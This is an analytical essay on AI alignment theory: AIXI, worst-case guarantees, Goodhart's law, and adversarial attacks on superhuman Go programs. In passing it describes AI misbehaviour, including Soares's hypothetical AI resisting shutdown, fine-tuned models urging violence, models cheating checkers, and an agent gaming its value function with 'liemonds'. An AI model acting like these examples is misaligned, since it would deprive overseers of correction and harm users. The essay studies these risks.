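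A related defence of P5 is that researchers need something exact to analyse. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) points out that people want strategies for making future AI safe, but that "future AI" is too informal a concept to evaluate. The paper therefore studies a well-defined algorithm instead, one that is generally intelligent but intractable, in the hope that its safety features can later carry over to tractable systems. This is a good reason to choose a precise model, but it supports choosing AIXI only to the extent that more realistic models are less precise or leave out the problem.

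### Kosoy's dilemma

Kosoy also argues for P5 without appealing to unforeseen situations. People often ask her why some particular puzzle about ideal agents is relevant to alignment. She answers that any AI we might design will either have or lack a given aspect of agency that we don't understand. If the AI lacks it, the AI is probably not capable enough to protect humanity. If the AI has it and we don't understand how or why, the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make the designers miss. She concludes that every fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant.

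The second half of the dilemma is stronger than it looks, because it doesn't require each gap in our understanding to be very dangerous. If an AI had ten aspects that nobody understood, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of spoiling its alignment, the chance of at least one spoiling it would be about 65 per cent. But ignorance about an aspect isn't always a danger to alignment. For example, engineers might not know why a system recognises faces so quickly but still have good evidence about what it does after recognising one.

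The first half of the argument works against someone who wants a single AI system to defend humanity, but much less well against someone who wants a limited assistant. Some researchers hope to use moderately capable AI systems for alignment research. They could accept a system that lacks several aspects of agency, since they don't expect it to protect anyone by itself. Kosoy could reply that they will still need a theory to judge the research it produces.

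Even if the dilemma succeeds, it supports a complete theory of agents more directly than a theory of ideal ones. Its conclusion is that we must understand every important aspect of agency, including how agents with limited computing power think, whereas AIXI has unlimited computing power. Kosoy starts from AIXI because it combines learning, a preference for simple explanations and planning in one definition, and then lists what it gets wrong.

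### Why one agent may not be enough

The remaining reasons for P5 are all reasons developers might be unable to name the one agent π<sub>0</sub> that their guarantee must cover.

Researchers may study maximally general agents because they don't know which architecture will matter. When Petillo asked Kosoy why she doesn't focus on the most widely used methods, she replied that nobody knows whether today's algorithms will be the ones that lead to artificial general intelligence. A theory of one architecture could be obsolete by the time anyone needs it. This reason is weaker if very capable systems will arrive soon, because developers will have less time to change architecture. In the interview, Kosoy said she thought AI that threatens human existence was still decades away. According to a footnote to the announcement by AIXI Labs, Wyeth increasingly expects short timelines, partly because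 his earlier view of the limits of language models led to poor predictions, and he is moving from curiosity-driven theory towards more direct safety work.

Uncertainty about architecture is also a reason to look for results that hold whatever the architecture, and these may not involve ideal agents. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) question the common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They argue that three kinds of error prevent this in realistic conditions. The chosen family of models may not contain the ideal solution (approximation error), the training data are only a sample (estimation error), and training may not find the best model in the family (optimisation error). Their argument applies to any learning paradigm and doesn't mention a maximally general agent. Because it concerns failure, it doesn't prove that an equally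 broad safety guarantee is possible, but it is a counterexample to the idea that only a theory of ideal agents can apply across architectures. AISI also accepts much of P1 and P3, and its agenda is to find out how training shapes the way a model generalises.

The agent may also redesign itself or build a successor, in which case a guarantee about the first version may not cover the second. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that have to reason about themselves as physical systems with parts that can change. *Unbounded analysis* discusses the simplest version of this, the tiling agents problem, which is to find an agent that would choose to build a successor with the same goals. An agent that checked its successor by simulating it exactly would have to be larger than the successor, so each generation would be weaker than the one before. Researchers therefore look for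 an agent that can approve a successor using general facts about it, without predicting each of its actions.

Self-modification is a good reason to want a guarantee for more than one agent. Developers need a class of agents that includes every successor its members build. This class could be quite small if its members only built successors that kept some safety property. AIXI is of little help here because it is outside its environment and has no action that would let it rewrite itself.

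The last reason is that safe conduct depends on understanding other agents. An AI that learns what people want has to treat them as agents with goals, and Kosoy wants her theory to include humans partly so that she can describe this kind of learning. She also wants guarantees about what happens when agents interact, such as an AI with a person or another AI. Alignment is itself a relation between agents, so a theory of it has to describe both agents in terms that allow their goals to be compared. The standard theory defines an agent's goal as a function of its own observations. A robot with a camera and a person with eyes observe different things, so the theory has no common terms for comparing their goals.

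This is the strongest of the three reasons because it doesn't rely on a forecast. Even if developers knew the final design of their AI and could stop it from changing, the problem would still involve people, whose design nobody chose. A critic could answer that the developers would then need a theory of only two kinds of agent. But a theory that applies to both brains and computer programs can't depend much on the details of either, so it would probably cover many other agents.

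It is still not a reason to study *maximally* general agents. People are far from ideal, and Kosoy lists the AIXI framework's focus on ideal agents, when real ones fall short, as a separate weakness. AIXI is also badly suited to a world with others like itself, because another AIXI is uncomputable and an environment that contains one is therefore not among the hypotheses AIXI considers. P5 is most convincing if we replace "maximally general agents" with "agents of very different kinds", including limited ones, in which case AIXI would be a place to start.

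### Only general agents, or general agents too

The argument has a strong conclusion, that alignment researchers should study only general agents, and a weak one, that they should study general agents as well as other kinds. AIXI Labs does not defend the strong conclusion, although its wording suggests it. The lab uses "only" to describe where researchers can pose the problem, and it plans to adapt its most promising methods to agents based on language models and test them on those agents. Kosoy told Petillo that theorists and experimenters should give each other questions to work on, and that extra effort should go into theory because it has fallen behind.

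The strong conclusion would not follow even if P5 were true, because somebody would still have to study each real machine to check that it meets the conditions of the proofs. Kosoy describes three ways her theory might eventually be useful, two of which involve deep learning. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning and combine it with the theory of agents, or they might reason by analogy from simple algorithms with proofs to complicated ones without them. The theory might also lead to entirely new algorithms that people understand from the start.

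The weak conclusion requires only that general agents reveal something that narrower models obscure, and there is some evidence that they do. According to *Unbounded analysis*, AIXI was the first complete specification of an agent with unlimited computing power, which let people show exactly how such an agent could fail to share human values. The same text extends the chess analogy back to the 1830s, when Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because the moves do not follow from one another by necessity, as the steps of a calculation do. Shannon's search tree of 1950 showed what Poe had missed.

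It then took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Alignment researchers may not have that long between a solution in principle and one that runs. *Unbounded analysis* also warns that theorists are more likely to miss their mistakes when nobody can run the code. They can simplify away the thing that confused them, or hide it in an equation term that they never explain how to calculate.

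How much effort the field should put into general agents therefore depends on time and alternatives, and P1 to P5 contain no estimate of either. Later reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagreed on this question. One considered Kosoy's agenda and the work on AIXI underrated, because people who hope to automate alignment research still have to decide what the automated researchers should work on. Another liked the agenda but thought AIXI-based safety work was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with plans that rely on automation. A third wanted to combine Kosoy's theory with scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and with AI control, which tries to prevent disasters even if a system is misaligned.

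## Why safety might need the worst case when capability does not

P2 is the premise that one safety failure may be irreversible, while most capability failures are not. If it is true, a developer can reasonably accept a coding assistant that gets one request in a hundred wrong and still reject a system that makes a fatal mistake once in a million decisions. People who expect alignment to be hard often add a second argument, that an agent keeps getting feedback that corrects its false beliefs and bad plans but gets none that corrects its values. The first argument is mostly arithmetic, whereas the second is a disputed prediction about how AI systems learn.

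### The cost of one failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding assistant saves ten minutes when it succeeds and wastes thirty when it fails. If it fails once per hundred requests, it still saves an average of 9.6 minutes per request. Users can also retry when it fails. If a model solves a hard problem in 30 per cent of independent attempts, ten attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one solution, and a programmer with good tests can tell which attempt worked.

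Repetition has the opposite effect when one failure is too many. If each of *N* decisions independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, then

$$P(\text{at least one catastrophe})=1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent over a million decisions and 99.995 per cent over ten million. To keep the total risk over ten million decisions to 1 per cent, developers would have to reduce *p* to about one in a billion.

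The formula assumes that decisions fail independently, but copies of the same model share flaws. At one extreme, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model has a flaw that ruins every decision, and otherwise it never fails. The chance of any failure in a run of a million decisions is then also one in a million. At the other extreme, exactly one of the million decisions will fail, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each decision still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but a catastrophe is certain. The total risk can't exceed *pN* under any pattern of dependence, so developers who don't know the pattern can still use *pN* as an upper limit.

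Real cases probably fall between these extremes. If developers think it equally likely that the failure rate is zero or two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure in a million decisions falls from 63 to 43 per cent. Shared flaws bunch failures together, which helps if only the first failure counts. Shared flaws also make backups less useful. Two checkers that each miss one dangerous plan in a thousand will both miss about one in a million if their errors are independent, but one in a thousand if they have the same blind spot.

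This arithmetic depends on whether people can recover from a failure, whether it is a failure of safety or of capability. An airliner that can't stay in the air has failed at its task, and the failure is irreversible for everyone aboard. A chatbot that insults a user has failed at safety, but its developer can apologise and retrain it. P2 therefore compares typical cases.

Aviation also shows that people accept some irreversible failures. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak says modern commercial flying has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights. At that rate, the formula above gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident in 16 million flights. People fly anyway, partly because a crash leaves the rest of the fleet intact and investigators can learn from it. Deaths per passenger kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. The catastrophes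 that most worry alignment researchers might leave nobody able to investigate, so P2 is much more convincing for those than for the ordinary misbehaviour of today's models.

### What the world corrects

Nate Soares, a co-author of MIRI's early agenda, made the best-known prediction about feedback in a 2022 post. He expects that some AI system will eventually start to work well far outside its training conditions, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and predicts that the system's alignment will not generalise the way its abilities do.

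His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped with this. When humans became clever enough to understand the process, they didn't adopt passing on their genes as their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying good food. But their abilities took them far beyond other animals, for example in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

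Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. The company trains an AI in video games and simulations, teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game, stops it from strip-mining in Minecraft, and finds that it answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities start to generalise. It keeps whatever it learned about thinking accurately, because accurate thinking is useful everywhere. But it begins to resist shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down can't achieve much, whatever its goals.

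Soares explains the difference by saying that good capabilities form an "attractor well". Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, just as arithmetic underlies the many facts about what happens when people pool their apples. But the same thinking can serve different goals, and no comparable force pulls a system's goal towards what its developers want.

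Later writers on alignment forums have expanded the argument. Suppose a model learns to calculate logarithms but also picks up a false rule that the answers usually start with 2. If it uses a wrong answer to design a bridge, the design fails in simulation, and the model has a reason to find the error. Suppose instead that training meant to make a model kind also gives it a desire to make people depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but it has no equivalent of the failed simulation to show that the desire is wrong. Flawed training also damages a model's capability less than its values. A model that learns to cheat a checking program has still become better at solving problems, although not at the task its developers intended.

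The reasoning is easier to assess in symbols. Let *U* be the agent's actual goal and *H* the goal its developers intended. Write *V<sub>U</sub>*(π) for how well policy π achieves *U* in expectation, and π<sub>U</sub> and π<sub>H</sub> for the best policies for each goal. Then by definition

$$V_U(\pi_U)\ge V_U(\pi_H)$$

A false belief usually makes the agent worse at achieving *U*, whatever *U* is, so the agent has a reason to correct it. But switching from *U* to *H* can't help the agent achieve *U*, however intelligent it is. The exception is an agent whose goal already includes wanting what its developers want. It would welcome correction, but training has to instil that wish first.

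The inequality applies to an agent that pursues one fixed goal, and trained models may not work that way. The training signal also isn't quite the only thing that corrects values, since users complain, developers retrain, and monitoring can catch misconduct. Barak considers detection more important than prevention for the most dangerous uses, partly because an attacker must avoid detection on every query but needs to get past a refusal only once. But people can correct only the misconduct they notice, and only while they can still intervene.

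For this reason, a lot depends on whether the left turn is sharp. If abilities grow gradually, developers can test their methods on a slightly weaker system before relying on them for the next one. Soares concedes that people who can foresee the problem and adjust their training have a better chance than natural selection had. He also says that good answers to moral questions are weak evidence either way. He acknowledges that this leaves sceptics with few warnings that could change their minds in time. He might change his own mind if powerful systems passed the relevant thresholds without a sharp left turn.

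### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from an offhand conjecture in a machine learning paper that a reward model, which scores outputs as a human judge would, usually generalises better than the system it trains. Millidge points out that the reward model is often a small network, sometimes a single layer, on top of a much larger language model. If a model needs so little extra training to judge outcomes, judging them is probably easier than bringing them about.

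He finds the same pattern in mathematics, where checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and in children, who know what they want long before they can get it. Adults rarely get into trouble by mistaking a bad situation for a good one; more often, they don't know what they want or can't achieve it. A language model can also learn a lot about values from ordinary text, because people love to discuss them.

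Millidge's argument about uncertainty is the most direct challenge to the supposed asymmetry. An agent that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and avoid it. The agent misses some opportunities this way, but the approach is usually safe. An agent that is unsure how to build a bridge has no such simple fallback, because it has to find a design that stands up. Safety in unfamiliar situations may therefore be easier than competence, provided that the agent recognises when it is unsure and has a harmless option available.

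Soares could accept much of this. His claim is about which goals an advanced AI acts on, and he doesn't predict that it will fail to understand human values. The humans in his analogy understand natural selection too. Millidge's evidence shows that a model can judge outcomes well, which helps if developers can make the system choose its actions by that judgement. Millidge says he doesn't completely understand how to do this for systems that act partly from habit and partly by planning. He also warns that a powerful system that optimises directly against a weaker reward model may exploit its errors, an example of Goodhart's law. The comparison with proofs is limited in a similar way, because judging a plan requires predicting what it will do, whereas a proof contains everything a checker needs.

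### Experiments on trained values

Since 2025, researchers have tested how far trained values spread, though only in models that had not gone through anything like a sharp left turn. Much of the work follows an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset, in this case one containing only insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated eradicating humans. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational framing had the same effect. The vulnerabilities alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, and what the code implied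 about the writer's purpose may have mattered.

If bad values can spread from a narrow source, good ones might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing but only standard data. On 53 evaluations that others had built independently of the new training data, the first model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

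In a harder test, the 5 per cent consisted entirely of conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations covering other subjects. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, for example, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked. The model with the beneficial rewards improved significantly on seven of them.

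They also tried to undo the training by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. On three broader measures of alignment, a comparison model's scores fell by an average of 0.36, while the scores of the model with the beneficial training fell by 0.10. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at this stage, so a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect. The beneficial training also raised the model's refusal rate in everyday conversations from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered.

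These results support Millidge's view that good values can spread beyond their training data, but they are far from showing the failure rates that the cost argument requires. A nine-point gain on an evaluation is an improvement in average behaviour, and a model could improve that much while its rarest and worst behaviour stayed the same.

There is also evidence that trained values weaken on inputs far from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful data in 12 combinations of model and dataset, then asked them 822 questions that allowed a harmful answer. Before the fine-tuning, they had measured how far the model's internal representation of each question was from the average for the training data. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73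 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). The relation for single questions is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

Format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. If good values also weaken as situations differ more from training, which this experiment didn't test, they would be weakest in the unfamiliar situations that the robustness argument is about, as Soares would expect. But abilities may weaken too, and an experiment would have to measure both over the same shift from training to show which generalises further.

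Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come closer to testing whether good values hold in situations far from those in training. They fine-tuned versions of a small model, previously trained only to be helpful, on 500 examples of safe behaviour and 500 of helpfulness. The safe examples followed one of four written codes, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, Aristotelian virtue or subordination to humans. Some versions were trained on many kinds of harmful request, and others on only harassment or only illegal acts. Even the narrow training made the models safer across a broad benchmark, including on types of request removed from the training data. But the code that did best after broad training did not always do best after narrow training. A developer who picks a method by its results on familiar cases may therefore pick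 the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

Another experiment gives reason for caution about measurements in this area. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, so the evidence is narrow, but a repair that depends on answer length can't be relied on in a new situation.

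Domingues and colleagues compared eight models after training on 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. Even an accurate overall failure rate therefore doesn't show how likely irreversible failures are.

### Very low rates or literal guarantees

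The greater harm from safety failures justifies requiring a very low failure rate, but not a rate of zero. If people will accept a total risk δ over *N* decisions, a failure rate of δ/*N* per decision is low enough, however the failures depend on one another. Average-case reasoning can support the same caution if it scores disasters realistically. In the earlier example with three environments, scoring the disaster in E3 at −100 instead of −50 would have cut policy A's average to −0.01, well below the cautious policy B's 0.40.

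Barak's proposal has this form. He wants developers to be able to choose how many "nines" of reliability they need, as in 99.999 per cent, and perhaps reach that level by spending more on safety. He says nobody knows how to do this today. He thinks AI is harder than aviation because it is developing much faster and can go wrong in too many ways for a single measure such as "landed safely". Soares asks for far less. In a footnote to his post, he calls the pursuit of provable safety guarantees "silly" and says he is fairly happy to call an AI safe if it has less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks our present prospects are so bad that this would be an improvement, though he doesn't find the risk acceptable in any ordinary sense. His belief in the feedback asymmetry evidently doesn't commit him to worst-case guarantees.

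A low failure rate is still hard to establish by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion decisions, developers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations the system will later face. If Soares is right, a change in the system's abilities could invalidate the result.

A worst-case guarantee over a limited class of situations can therefore be a practical way to reach a low rate. Suppose developers can prove that a system is safe in every situation in a class *C*. Then

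$$P(\text{failure})\le P(\text{situation outside }C)$$

They don't need to know how likely the situations inside *C* are, and *C* doesn't have to contain every computable environment. For a rate of one in a billion, *C* has to contain all but a billionth of what the system will meet. P1 makes the missing fraction hard to estimate, because the missing situations are mostly ones nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to make *C* broader than the known cases seem to require. By P3, an estimate based on ordinary use is also no longer valid once an adversary can choose the situation.

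## Adversarial inputs, from outside and from the agent's own planning

P3 is the premise that search makes rare failures common, whether an outside adversary searches for them or the agent finds them while planning. For example, a Go program that badly misjudges one position in a billion may never lose that way to ordinary opponents, but an opponent who has found such a position can steer every game towards it. The evidence that outside adversaries can do this is strong. It is more controversial whether an agent's own planning works against its designers, and the answer depends on how the agent chooses its plans.

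### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In 2022, the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which learns by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs purely to beat KataGo. The researchers expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because every game it trained on included an opponent trying to win. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

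The best attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo looks ahead by exploring possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in "visits" per move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, but it still lost 72 per cent of its games to the attacker at 10 million.

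Most amateurs can beat the winning program at Go. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudges, and human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

Game theorists have a worst-case measure of this weakness, which they call exploitability. Write *V*(π, σ) for player π's expected result against opponent σ, and *v*\* for the result that perfect play guarantees. Then

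$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma)\;\ge\;v^*-V(\pi,\hat\sigma)$$

where σ̂ is any particular opponent. The minimum covers every possible opponent, and nobody can compute it for Go, which has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. Training an attacker gives only the lower bound on the right. An experiment can therefore prove that a program is exploitable, but a failed attack can't prove that it isn't.

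The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked, though they couldn't see its weights, and KataGo didn't learn from its defeats. Anyone who can download a model or query it freely has much the same advantages. The experiment is evidence of how easily search finds failures, but not of how harmful they are, because a Go program that loses can play again.

### What the defences achieved

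KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the attacker further, which raised its win rate from zero to 92 per cent and took only 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. They also found an entirely different weakness. The developer added examples of the new attacks in February 2024, but another attacker still won 56 per cent of its games against the May version at 65,536 visits.

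Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks in advance. They trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each version quickly learned to beat the attacker it was trained against in more than 95 per cent of games. Yet the final attacker beat the final version in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that had never trained against the intermediate versions won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power.

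The remaining defence was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the vulnerability. The new program reached professional strength but was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Self-play is therefore a likely cause, because a program that plays only against opponents that reason as it does may never explore the positions that both misjudge.

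The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. Against the version from the ninth round, raising the search from 256 to 1,024 visits a little more than quadrupled the computing that the fresh attacker needed. But Tseng and colleagues had set standards lower than a worst-case guarantee, and none of the defended programs met both of them. A program had to make no losing blunder that a human would avoid, and training a winning attacker had to take a lot of computing. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, and humans can defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular examples without learning what they had in common.

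Some researchers want adversarial training to continue throughout an AI's life, as an immune system keeps learning from new infections. The nine rounds of adversarial training in Go were a small trial of this idea and gave partial protection. Partial protection is useful if the system can recover from the failures that still occur, but P2 is about failures that would kill everyone.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in image classifiers, language models and robots. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, offers the best guess that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every machine learning system that did anything non-trivial. Image classification does have some worst-case guarantees, which are proofs that no change below a certain size can alter the label a classifier gives a picture. One leading method in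 2022 could certify correct labels for 77.8 per cent of pictures in a standard test. When the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to humans, the figure fell to 54.6 per cent. These proofs don't cover rotating the picture.

The same text gives a 20 per cent chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45 per cent chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35 per cent chance that they never do. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe, even if small or temporary losses remain possible. These are subjective estimates from March 2023, and the Go defences date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't establish how robust today's systems are, but they are enough to refute the general claim that a system with excellent average performance must also be free of gross failures.

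### Goodhart's law and one bad plan in a million

KataGo contains a small version of the harder problem. One part estimates the chance of winning from each position, and another uses those estimates to search for moves. More search usually makes KataGo harder to beat, because the rules of Go are exact and a deep enough search can reach a position that shows an estimate was wrong. An agent in the real world may have no such check. If it uses a learned score to decide which outcomes people would want, looking further ahead can produce more outcomes to score without revealing that the score is wrong.

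By Goodhart's law, such a score will tend to stop tracking what people want once the agent optimises it hard. *Why Agent Foundations?* (John Wentworth, 2022) tells the story of a Soviet factory that was supposed to produce as many nails as possible and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel, and neither result required anyone at the factory to want bad nails.

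Wentworth sees the same danger at two points in AI training. People label behaviour as good or bad by how it looks, so a powerful AI trained on those labels might build a world that only looks wonderful. Even with perfect labels, the AI might learn a goal that merely coincided with good labels during training, and then pursue that goal in other situations.

How much damage an agent does by choosing its highest-scored plan depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose it gives each plan a score *U* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the plan's true value and *E* is the error. Choosing the highest score favours both high *V* and high *E*. If *V* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of the winning score is error. The best-scored of a thousand plans then has an expected true value 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best-scored of a million is 3.4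 above it. In this case, searching more plans inflates the winning score further but still finds better plans on average.

The result is very different if errors are rare and enormous. Suppose nearly all scores are accurate, but one plan in a million is harmful and has a higher score than any honest plan. If the agent draws *k* plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, then

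$$P(\text{it carries out an overrated plan})=1-(1-10^{-6})^k\approx 1-e^{-k/10^6}$$

| Plans considered | Chance of carrying out an overrated plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

This is the formula for repeated decisions from the previous section, except that *k* now counts the plans the agent considers for a single decision. A stronger planner makes the agent more dangerous even though the score's flaws are unchanged.

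A guarantee about every plan would remove the danger. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε, so that |*U*(*p*) − *V*(*p*)| ≤ ε for every plan *p*. Let *p̂* be the plan with the highest score and *p*\* the plan with the highest true value. Then

$$V(\hat p)\ge U(\hat p)-\varepsilon\ge U(p^*)-\varepsilon\ge V(p^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many plans the agent considers. A score that is accurate for 999,999 plans in a million does not guarantee this. The bell-curve example shows that a weaker property can sometimes be enough. A commenter in the debate described below suggested that a score may be good enough if selecting hard for it still brings a corresponding gain in true value, even if someone trying to make the true value low could exploit it.

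### True Names

Wentworth thinks that people can sometimes escape Goodhart's law. He calls a mathematical definition a "True Name" if it continues to match the intended concept however hard someone optimises it. His example is an electronic device that might leak secrets by radio. Its designers ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal signals, but an adversary uses more complicated statistics to recover some of the information anyway. If the designers had ensured zero mutual information instead, no adversary could have learned anything from the radio signal.

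A small example shows the difference. Suppose the secret signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks *Y* = *X*<sup>2</sup>. The correlation is zero, because *Y* is equally high when *X* is −1 and when it is 1. But someone who hears *Y* = 0 knows that *X* is 0. Mutual information counts this leak:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify *X* completely. It is zero only if *X* and *Y* are independent, in which case anything an eavesdropper computes from *Y* is also independent of *X*. Zero mutual information is therefore a worst-case guarantee against every eavesdropper on that channel, but it doesn't cover other channels, such as the device's electricity use.

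Wentworth wants a True Name for human values, if they have one, or else for something that points to them or can stand in for them, such as an AI's openness to correction. He also wants True Names for "goal" and "optimiser", so that researchers could check a trained system for goals its developers didn't intend. Looking for these leads to more basic questions, such as what a world model is and how an agent can model a world that it is part of. This is his case for working on agent foundations. It supports looking for exact definitions of the concepts that describe agents, but doesn't by itself favour AIXI or any other ideal agent.

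The radio example shows that some concepts have True Names, but human values may not be among them. Wentworth also admits that people have solved Goodhart problems without formal theory. Competitive markets and reputations gave us good nails long before economists had a robust theory of either, and an encryption method called the one-time pad was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and that the AI failures he fears would look fine at first. This reply relies on P2, since trial and error works well for making nails.

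### Where is the adversary?

Wentworth's argument puzzled a forum user called DragonGod, who asked in February 2023 why the safety properties of powerful AI systems had to withstand adversaries at all. DragonGod could see why ChatGPT needed protection, because some of its 100 million users were deliberately trying to break it. But DragonGod thought that if an AI was trying to break its own safety properties, its designers had already made a massive mistake somewhere else, and asked what would put those properties under pressure in a properly designed AI.

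One commenter answered that the agent's own planner would produce adversarial inputs. In the agent with three networks described earlier, the planner looks for whatever the rating network, or value function, scores most highly. It can find overrated plans without any hostility towards people, because those plans are the best by the agent's own standard. The commenter exempted language models, which had no planner of this kind, and said that designing an agent that surpassed humans without such a search would be an important advance in alignment.

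A sceptic replied that a planner is a tool that the rest of the agent uses. An agent that can reflect on how it plans has no motive to use the tool in a way that defeats its own purposes. People usually build on methods that have worked before, rather than search all possible plans for the one that would excite them most. They would think it foolish to pay someone to write the most convincing plan possible, because they know they can be fooled.

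Another participant in the discussion argued that humans prove an agent can function without flawless values. Suppose a genie writes a 30,000-word book optimized to convince you that it contains the solution to alignment. You would be convinced, but probably wrong. Such a book is an adversarial input for a human, and people get by without being immune to such inputs because they don't go looking for them.

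The human example is weaker than it seems, because it depends on whose standard we use. If the standard is a person's own values, the person can't be misaligned with them in the sense that worries AI developers. Human evolution is a closer parallel to AI training, and by its standard people have exploited many errors. The commenter who blamed the planner made a similar point. Intelligent people who care about saving lives have considered scanning people's brains and running their minds on a computer, and some of them like the idea, even though nothing in human evolution rewarded this and the uploaded people would have no genes.

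### Diamonds and liemonds

The defender of Wentworth's premise illustrated the disagreement with an AI that its designers train to make as many diamonds as possible. Training is imperfect, so the AI's value function rates "liemonds", fakes that are much easier to make, as highly as diamonds. The AI can study how to make diamonds, study how to make liemonds, or simulate other superintelligences that might manipulate it. If it is reflective, it will avoid the simulation. But it has no such reason to avoid liemonds, and it will make them instead of diamonds because it can produce far more of them.

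The sceptic agreed that this AI would accept a liemond if handed one, but saw no reason why it would try to make one. In training, it earned rewards for steps that lead to diamonds, such as learning geology or asking at a jeweller's shop. Making a liemond takes a different process, which nobody carries out by accident while trying to get a diamond. The AI uses its planner to find ways to get diamonds, not ways to get the highest possible score. Similarly, people who want to make a million dollars don't look for ways to convince themselves they already have.

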